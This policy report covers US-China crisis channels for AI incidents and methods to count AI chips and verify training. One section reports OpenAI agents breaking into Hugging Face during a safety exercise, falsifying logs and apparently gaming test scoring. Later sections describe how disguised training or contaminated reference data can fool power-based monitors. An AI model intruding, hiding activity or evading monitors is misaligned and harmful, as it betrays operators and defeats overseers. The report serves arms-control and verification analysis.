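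In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres exchanged routine notices, such as advance warning of missile tests, so their staff and equipment were already in regular use when something unusual happened. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, so a crisis channel can be used to make accusations as well as to reassure.

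None of these arrangements could make a government talk when it did not want to. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. War on the Rocks argues that a government's failure to do what was expected can itself provide early warning, but a missed call can also mean that officials are still deciding what to say.

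The people who staff a hotline may therefore matter more than its equipment. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much priority each government gave it. An AI channel would need people available at all hours who could read computer logs and knew which minister to contact.

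### Earlier proposals for military AI

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting the naval agreement to AI. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near another country's forces. A human captain who receives an unexpected signal can slow down and ask what it means, but an autonomous boat may continue its programmed manoeuvre, and its owner may not learn of the encounter until later. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of agreed areas and sharing information about how armed forces test them. The United States and China have not made such an agreement.

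In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to check that their weapons are legal, test them thoroughly and be able to switch them off if they behave unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and the promises are not binding.

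The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both supported a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of those attending supported the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The declarations may still influence how other armed forces use AI, but they don't establish a contact for Washington or Beijing to call when something goes wrong.

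### If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company

In July 2026, during a safety exercise at OpenAI, nearly 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the American broadcaster VOA. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

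If the victim had been a Chinese company, with the same dates and the incident channel already in place, the company would have detected the attack first and told the Chinese authorities. The authorities would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, perhaps from American servers, and might well have suspected an American intelligence agency. The US government would have had nothing to report for another week, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done.

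If the two governments used the channel only to admit incidents, China would therefore hear nothing when it most needed an explanation, so they would also have to use it to ask questions. Beijing could describe the attack and ask whether any American developer recognised it. Washington would then have to reach every leading laboratory quickly and get honest answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even with such a rule, OpenAI could not have reported something it had not noticed, but an urgent question from Beijing might have led it to investigate sooner.

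American specialists have suggested different thresholds for giving notice. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This attack would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, a break-in at a company that hosts AI models might not qualify, although it could look more like espionage than a hospital failure would. Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports and be easier for companies to accept. The governments could combine the two by answering questions about any suspicious intrusion but volunteering information only about the most serious ones.

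In their first message after OpenAI had found the cause, the Americans would need to say when the attack began, which systems the agents had entered and whether the agents were still running. They would also say that no government agency had ordered the attack, and explain how to recognise and block any remaining agents. They would be less willing to describe the software flaws the agents had used, since Chinese intelligence could use them elsewhere. The Chinese company might also refuse to say what the agents had copied. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well both sides protect such information.

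China would still have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose its officials initially see a 30% chance that the attack was a deliberate American operation. They think the United States would report an accident 95% of the time if it was one, and would falsely claim an accident 80% of the time if it was not. After the message, the chance of a deliberate attack is:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

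The message has barely changed their view, because a guilty government would probably send it too. Now suppose the United States also hands over detailed records and lets Chinese engineers question OpenAI's staff. If an innocent government would do this 70% of the time and a guilty one only 10%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.06

Cooperation is persuasive only if it would be difficult or damaging for a guilty government. Promising prompt notice can also make silence look like guilt. If the United States sent no message, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack would rise from 30% to about 63%, since an innocent government would be expected to speak up. But in the first week, American officials would have been silent because they did not yet know what had happened. The two sides would need to agree in advance not to treat a delay as an admission of guilt.

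Some evidence would suggest an accident. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the real attack and concluded that it seemed to be aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). An intelligence agency would be unlikely to have that aim. But METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, and the falsified logs would give Chinese investigators a reason to doubt American records. As with Johnson's aircraft, they could run a quicker test by checking whether the intrusions stopped when the United States said it had shut the agents down.

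A state could also claim that its espionage was an accident, particularly if the channel made accidents easy to excuse. The claim would become less believable each time the state made it.

### What each side wants

The War on the Rocks article defends the channel as an alternative to doing nothing rather than to a treaty. The United States and China both want to win the AI competition, but neither wants a war that starts with a mistake, such as the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. A channel can reduce that risk without slowing either country's research or changing the balance between them. The article accepts that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures and that a channel is unlikely to deter a state that intends to attack. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Two months of announcements have not produced a working channel, which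 supports that warning.

Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the state think tank where Li works, want the two countries to agree on terms for AI risks first. The confusion in Geneva and the disagreement over "AI" and "SI" support this view. An official who reports a "loss of control" should know whether the recipient will take that to mean a misbehaving chatbot or a system that has escaped onto the internet. But the governments do not need a complete vocabulary before they start. The naval agreement listed specific actions that captains should avoid, and an AI agreement could begin with a few examples of incidents that both sides would report.

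Chinese officials also want a broader arrangement than a US–China channel. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump rejected a similar idea in Shenzhen. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could lead to that discussion, though exchanging methods is much easier than requiring companies to use them.

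American sceptics suspect that Beijing mainly wants relief from export controls. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China says it is behind, wins concessions on that basis and leaves Washington regretting the agreement, as with China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under Obama. Remler wants American negotiators to keep their expectations modest and focus on national interests. The suspicion is mutual, since Sullivan says China treats American proposals for restrictions as traps.

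Events in November give some reason to think that China's position has changed since Geneva. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China asked for cooperation on AI safety without mentioning the new limit on rented chips, and United Daily News reported two days later that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue. But Xi may simply have wanted a friendly summit. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese officials still responded through the channel after Washington tightened its controls again with no summit approaching.

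## Finding and counting AI chips

To enforce a limit on AI chips, each side would need a fairly accurate count of the other's chips and a good chance of discovering a hidden project before it finished. A channel for reporting incidents could work even if neither government knew how many chips the other had.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the American organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the main ways to locate chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several independent methods together, so that if a state defeats one, another is still likely to catch it.

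| Method | What it detects | How it can fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a registry | Chips the owner admits to having | The owner leaves some out | Within a year |
| Serial numbers, seals and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Swapped labels, or no access | Possible now |
| Factory records | New chips | Smuggling, or a rival's own factories | Possible now if factories cooperate |
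| Satellite and thermal images | Large data centres | Small, buried or disguised sites | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Private generators, or factories with similar demand | Possible now if utilities cooperate |
| Location checks in chips | Chips that have moved | A stolen digital key | Secure versions need years of work |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Hidden sites and false records | Few staff, or loyal ones | Possible now, with uncertain results |

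### Declarations and inspections

Scher and Thiergart's simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each government registers every data centre that houses AI chips, along with the number of chips and their owners, and updates the registry when chips move. Inspectors visit the sites and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the registry. Between visits, cameras monitor the chips, and seals show whether anyone has opened the equipment. Scher and Thiergart would also move chips into a small number of sites so that there are fewer places to monitor. Different companies could still own the chips at these sites.

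A count of American chips could begin with a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though some of it is outside the United States. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so a count of chips in China would miss these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud companies identify their customers.

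Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a state declares 1.5 million chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them, about 2.1%, to another site. If inspectors choose 200 serial numbers at random from the whole registry and ask to see those chips, their chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − 0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The result assumes that each label is on the right chip. In December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A state could instead put genuine labels on broken chips, so inspectors would also need to test some of the chips they sampled. A larger sample would not help inspectors find chips that the state never declared, because their serial numbers would not be in the registry.

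### How large a hidden project would be

Whether 32,000 missing chips matter depends on what a state could do with them. During training, an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the calculation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is:

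Work per chip: 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

Power: 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts (MW)

The 1.4 kilowatts include each chip's share of the other equipment in the data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a similar figure, about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

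*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden project that broke the lowest limit could look very different from one that broke the highest.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Appearance of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | A very large data centre |
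| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | A data centre with conspicuous cooling equipment |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Easy to mistake for an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | A few shipping containers |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it usually has cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

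The 10 MW figure comes from a single study of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. In the study's test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could perhaps conceal even 100,000 H100s, though with difficulty.

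A 10 MW site can hold about 7,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. In a year, the same site could complete about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a state willing to wait that long could come close to a 10²⁶ FLOP run without building anything that satellites would be likely to notice.

Better algorithms make AI training easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, as researchers found for image recognition, it falls tenfold in about two and a half years. A model that once took 32,000 chips and 45 MW would then take 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. An agreement could lower its FLOP limit to account for this, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites.

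A state could also divide the work among ten sites of 3,200 chips each. Together they would have enough compute for the 10²⁶ run, and each would use only 4.5 MW. Data moves more slowly between sites than within one, so the run would probably take longer. Scher and Thiergart expect methods of training across several sites to improve, and warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could eventually take part in a large run, so they would rather track chips than look for buildings.

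Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Counting chips can therefore help limit large training runs and very large numbers of copies of a model, but not a small secret group of copies working on cyberattacks.

### Looking for data centres from outside

The research group Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then uses that figure to estimate the power and probable number of chips inside.

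Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to about June 2025. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so coloured traces around some of the fans indicated that they were turning. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still running. A second building had moving fans and cars parked outside in May, and a third was operating by August. Epoch estimated that the site then used 170 MW for computing and had processing power equal to 81,000 H100s.

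Epoch could not tell from the images which chips were inside, so it inferred this from company statements, the chips Huawei had available and a reported figure for how full the racks were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges this limit, which the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in 2024, but argues that the images are still a useful check on companies' claims. For example, Elon Musk announced that his Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had reached 1,000 MW, but Epoch found only 350 MW of cooling there, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

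Epoch's cooling model has done fairly well where Epoch could compare its results with other evidence. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figures, although Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data. Epoch expects 80% of the model's power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same margin applied to Horinger's compute, the site could have the equivalent of 58,000 to 113,000 H100s. Either end of that range differs from Epoch's estimate by roughly enough compute for a 10²⁶ run.

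Some errors are much larger. Epoch first estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin used 1,500 MW, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which removes another clue.

Epoch also has to find a site before it can measure it. In November 2026 it estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, but thought the share could be from 30% to 78%. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the database's 86 sites were Chinese, and attributes this to a lack of public evidence. Horinger does little to fill this gap, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's.

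A state could disguise a site to hide it. Huawei's largest data centre, in Guizhou province, looks like a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, although The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that it hums constantly. Huawei has not kept the centre secret, and its size would make it easy to find anyway. A smaller site would be better disguised as a plain factory, particularly if other factories nearby already produced heat.

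Thermal cameras can detect that heat and help show whether a site is running. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but a rival can refuse to let drones into its airspace. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because the rival's government may control the utility. Data centres also use about the same power day and night, but so do metal smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. In the United States alone, officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors can therefore use electricity records to choose which sites to investigate, but can rarely use them to establish what a site contains.

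Teague and colleagues considered whether a state might hide its chips under the sea. The sea would cool the equipment, and in deep or rough water satellites would probably not detect the heat. But training needs frequent repairs, which would be hard to make on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, but it would still have to build pressure-resistant containers and lay a power cable, using one of only about 60 cable ships in the world. Teague and colleagues think a state is more likely to use an underground site or a disguised building on land.

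### Tracing chips from the factory

New chips are easier to trace than data centres because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips and does most of the packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a declared data centre.

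Koopmanschap and Barten consider this one of the more reliable parts of a treaty, because it works equally well whether the limit is 100,000 chips or 1,000. If a factory refused inspection, the other parties could cut off its equipment and supplies. The method needs cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other countries, so the United States and China could not set it up alone.

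China's own factories would be the hardest to include. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories. An inspector who counted only wafers might conclude that China could soon produce a very large number of AI chips.

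Counting memory gives a very different estimate. In 2026 Nvidia had access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, which expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Processors without enough memory are of little use for training, so inspectors would need to count both. Epoch also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced for it in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling on that scale might not worry an American official who wanted to stay ahead, but missing it would be a very large error in an inventory meant to detect 32,000 missing chips.

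Legal sales are easier to count than smuggled or Chinese-made chips, because the seller keeps records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. This is a strong argument against the exports for anyone who wants to preserve the American lead. The exports would help somewhat with verification, though, since American officials would at least know how many chips had arrived and who had bought them.

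### Chips that report where they are

A chip can help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending the message, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

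The key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip elsewhere. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand attack by a skilled state that had the chip in its own laboratory. In 2024 they expected that a secure new design would take at least two years, and that the new chips would then take more than a year to make up most of the world's compute.

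They thought a separate security processor, sealed in the same case as an existing chip, might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. If anyone tampered with the case, the device could destroy the chip. But inspectors would have to find the existing chips before fitting the processors, so this would help more with tracking an inventory than with creating one.

American lawmakers have shown interest in simpler versions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. By December 2025, Nvidia had developed optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in from how long it took to reply. The software may help an honest company notice a theft, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

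These measures serve American export controls. Under a treaty, China would have to trust the device too, and both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips would need it. That trust would be hard to establish. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down. Joint design and testing might reassure both governments but would add to the delay.

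### People who know about a hidden site

A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying the methods closest to ready, because none depends on new technology. States can also spy without the rival's consent. But a government that learned of a site from a spy might be unable to show others its evidence without exposing the source.

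The number of people involved makes a considerable difference. If each worker independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is:

With 200 workers: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

With 20 workers: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

In practice the chances are not independent, because a government can discourage all the workers at once by threatening their families, and it can choose loyal staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years despite its size. Whistleblowers are probably most useful against large projects, which satellites are also most likely to find. But a worker might report a well-disguised building that satellites had missed.

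### Chips made before an agreement

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody has recorded where each one went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If one state had all of those, it could do about 31 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time.

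Even the count of traced chips is an estimate. Epoch AI compiled its chip sales data from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the totals don't come from a list of serial numbers.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In the relabelling case, prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, more than enough for a 10²⁵ run. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data-centre projects in Xinjiang. The United States had already restricted sales of advanced chips by then, but some of the technology may have been legal to sell, so the documents do not prove smuggling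 in every case.

To check a rival's first declaration, inspectors could compare it with an independent estimate:

Expected stock = imports + domestic production − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose inspectors estimate from the records that a state has 1.5 million H100-class chips, give or take 10%, and the state declares 1.45 million. The gap of 50,000 is well within the 150,000 margin of error, so inspectors would have no good reason to accuse the state of hiding chips. But 50,000 hidden chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 58 days. To notice even 32,000 missing chips, inspectors would need an estimate accurate to about 2%.

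They could narrow the margin by comparing several kinds of records, such as Nvidia's deliveries, memory shipments, customs files and data centres' past electricity bills. They would also need evidence that chips reported as scrapped no longer work. An amnesty for smuggled chips would help, because a state is unlikely to declare them if doing so leads to new sanctions. Washington might find that hard to accept, since it would be forgiving violations of its own export rules.

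If inspectors then tracked all new production, a hidden stock could no longer grow. Some of its chips would fail each year, and it would become a smaller share of the world's compute as newer chips were built. But the remaining chips would become more useful as algorithms improved. After two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the image-recognition rate, 32,000 hidden H100s could do in 90 days what would have taken 320,000 of them at the start. A state that hid its old chips from the first inventory would therefore have less reason to worry about falling behind, which would strengthen the other side's case for insisting on an accurate count before it agreed to any limit.

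## Checking what declared chips are used for

Inspectors could count a rival's chips perfectly and still not know whether a data centre was being used to answer customers' questions, train a forbidden model or look for flaws in foreign networks. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that the work a state declares took place as described and that it accounts for everything the chips did. They have to do this without learning enough to copy the model.

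| Method | What inspectors learn | Main cost | How it fails | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating samples of recorded training | Whether the record is true | A few per cent of the original compute, and a data centre both sides trust | Forged records, or understated efficiency | Years of work |
| Testing claimed training data | Whether the model learned from it | Little compute | Small or disguised additions | Research |
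| Network taps | Traffic between chips | A device on every monitored link | Traffic that resembles permitted work | Design stage |
| Limits on links between chips | Almost nothing | Less flexible data centres | Small training jobs | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power and timing signatures | The type of work, and roughly how much | Probes or meters, and access to the site | Disguised training | Laboratory tests |
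| Signed reports from chips | Whatever the report covers | New or better-protected chips | A stolen key, or a dishonest manufacturer | On sale, but perhaps not secure against states |
| Rule-enforcing hardware | Whether the chip kept the rule | A sealed device for each chip | Tampering, or misuse as an off switch | Up to two years to design and test one version |
| Replaying inference | Which model wrote an answer | Trusted servers that hold the model | Answers that inspectors never receive | Tests on models of up to 30 billion weights |

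### Repeating part of the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 large language model, proposed a scheme that researchers still draw on. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and regular copies of the partially trained weights. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the weights in the chip's memory and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short code that anyone with the same file can reproduce, but that doesn't reveal the file's contents.

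Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask the developer for the transcript that accounts for each one. They load one saved copy of the weights on computers that both sides trust, repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two will differ slightly because chips do not always round numbers the same way.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. The chance that they find at least one violation is:

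Detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a share f of chips (or stretches of training) breaks the rule, n random checks will find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 3% of chips break the rule, 100 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that the developer cannot predict their choice. A developer that knew which chips they would pick could avoid using those chips for violations, and the probability of detection would fall to zero. The formula also assumes that the records are honest, so that a check on an offending chip always exposes it. If the records revealed only half of the violations, 100 checks would find one about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Shavit's random copying nearly meets the assumption that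 a check always exposes an offending chip. A chip that saves a copy every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Inspectors would also examine the chips for damage, because most ways of disabling the firmware leave marks.

Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run anywhere in the world within 30 days would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed there were 10 million chips worldwide, about half the current estimate, so the number of inspections needed might now be higher.

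A developer could still cheat by understating how efficiently its chips work. Suppose it says they reach 40% of their theoretical speed when they reach 50%. It could then finish the declared training in four-fifths of the claimed time and use the chips for something else in the remaining fifth. Inspectors would need a good independent estimate of how fast the work should run. They would also need the trusted computers, which must hold a developer's most valuable secrets without leaking them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

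A rule may also restrict what a model learns from, for example by banning training on code that exploits software flaws. The developer could list harmless text in the transcript and train on something else. Inspectors could expose a crude swap by repeating a stretch of training, because the weights would come out differently. They can also test the saved weights, since a model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text that is new to it. If the listed text gives no such advantage, the list is probably false. These tests are less likely to catch a little forbidden data spread through a large permitted set. Baker and colleagues still regard detecting code and data designed to pass a partial repeat as an open problem.

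### Watching or limiting the links between chips

The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, because each holds only part of the model or works on only part of the data. A network tap is a device on the connection that copies this traffic. Trusted computers would compare the copy with the traffic the declared work should have produced. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions need new hardware next to each chip. Engineers have not yet settled on a suitable tap or a way to analyse what it collects. A tap would also collect fragments of the model and its data, so the developer would need to be sure that none of this left the building.

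Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the links between groups of chips instead, which reveals almost nothing. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections and a very slow one to the outside. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second for its users, at 4 bytes each, needs an outside link of only 0.4 megabytes a second. To train a model with a trillion weights together with other groups, it might have to send about 2 terabytes after every update, which would take 58 days over the same link. A training run needs many thousands of updates, and even a link 100 times faster would need 14 hours for each one.

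Developers are learning to train with less communication, so the limit would have to be strict. It also would not prevent training inside a group. In 90 days, 128 H100s can do about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is far too little to train a new frontier model but more than enough to adapt an existing one. Scher and Thiergart still find the approach especially promising because it requires only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

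### Telling training from inference by power use

In each step of training, a chip processes some data, calculates how the model's weights should change, and updates them. Power use drops briefly during the update, and inference has no equivalent drop. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. They tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into types, could recognise training in models that were not in its own training data.

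*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the sensors already built into nine types of Nvidia chip to detect training. This costs almost nothing and does not slow the chips down, but the operator controls the software that reads the sensors, so the results can be trusted only if the hardware prevents forged readings. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a data centre running only inference on 10,000 chips would produce about 300 false alarms per round of checks.

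Both classifiers learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different. Inspectors using this method do not have to guess how a state might disguise its training. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so inspectors would still have to find out what it was.

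Inspectors may not be allowed to put a probe on every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in a cycle of about one second, which the simulated meter detects.

| Experiment | Main result | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|
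| Rahman and Tajdari: built-in sensors, nine chip types | 98.2% of classifications correct | 43% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one chip | 97% of classifications correct | Found 48–88% of disguised training, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson: probe on one chip | Flagged at least 99.9% of training, including five disguises | Found none of one disguised run after training contaminated the reference recordings |
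| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated data-centre meter | Found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes | Found as few as 27% within five minutes, but at least 87% within a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69%. The one that worked best against the simulated meter varied the amount of work in each cycle. In small tests, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93 to 267% more compute. A state with plenty of chips might accept this inefficiency.

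Kimpson's most worrying result came when he mixed 18 five-second samples of training into the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm level. The monitor then missed his best-hidden training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it only with ordinary training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to supervise the original recordings closely and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

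These experiments are encouraging but small. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight chips. The simulated meter also responds to a repeating cycle, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

### Hardware that signs reports or enforces rules

Chips could also report on their own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers three kinds of report: how much computing the chip has done, what type of work it was, and whether the work had an agreed property, such as using an approved model. A protected part of the chip would take the measurements and sign the report with a secret key, without revealing code or data. Nvidia already sells chips with this kind of protected part.

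Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method. But, as with location checks, a state that extracted a chip's signing key could sign false reports, so states might have to replace existing chips.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which James Petrie and colleagues described in a three-part series in 2025, could also block forbidden work. It relies on a sealed security processor beside the AI chip, like the one proposed for checking chips' locations. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory, as in Shavit's scheme, and compare them with the declared work. It could also control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could add one version of FlexHEG to existing chips.

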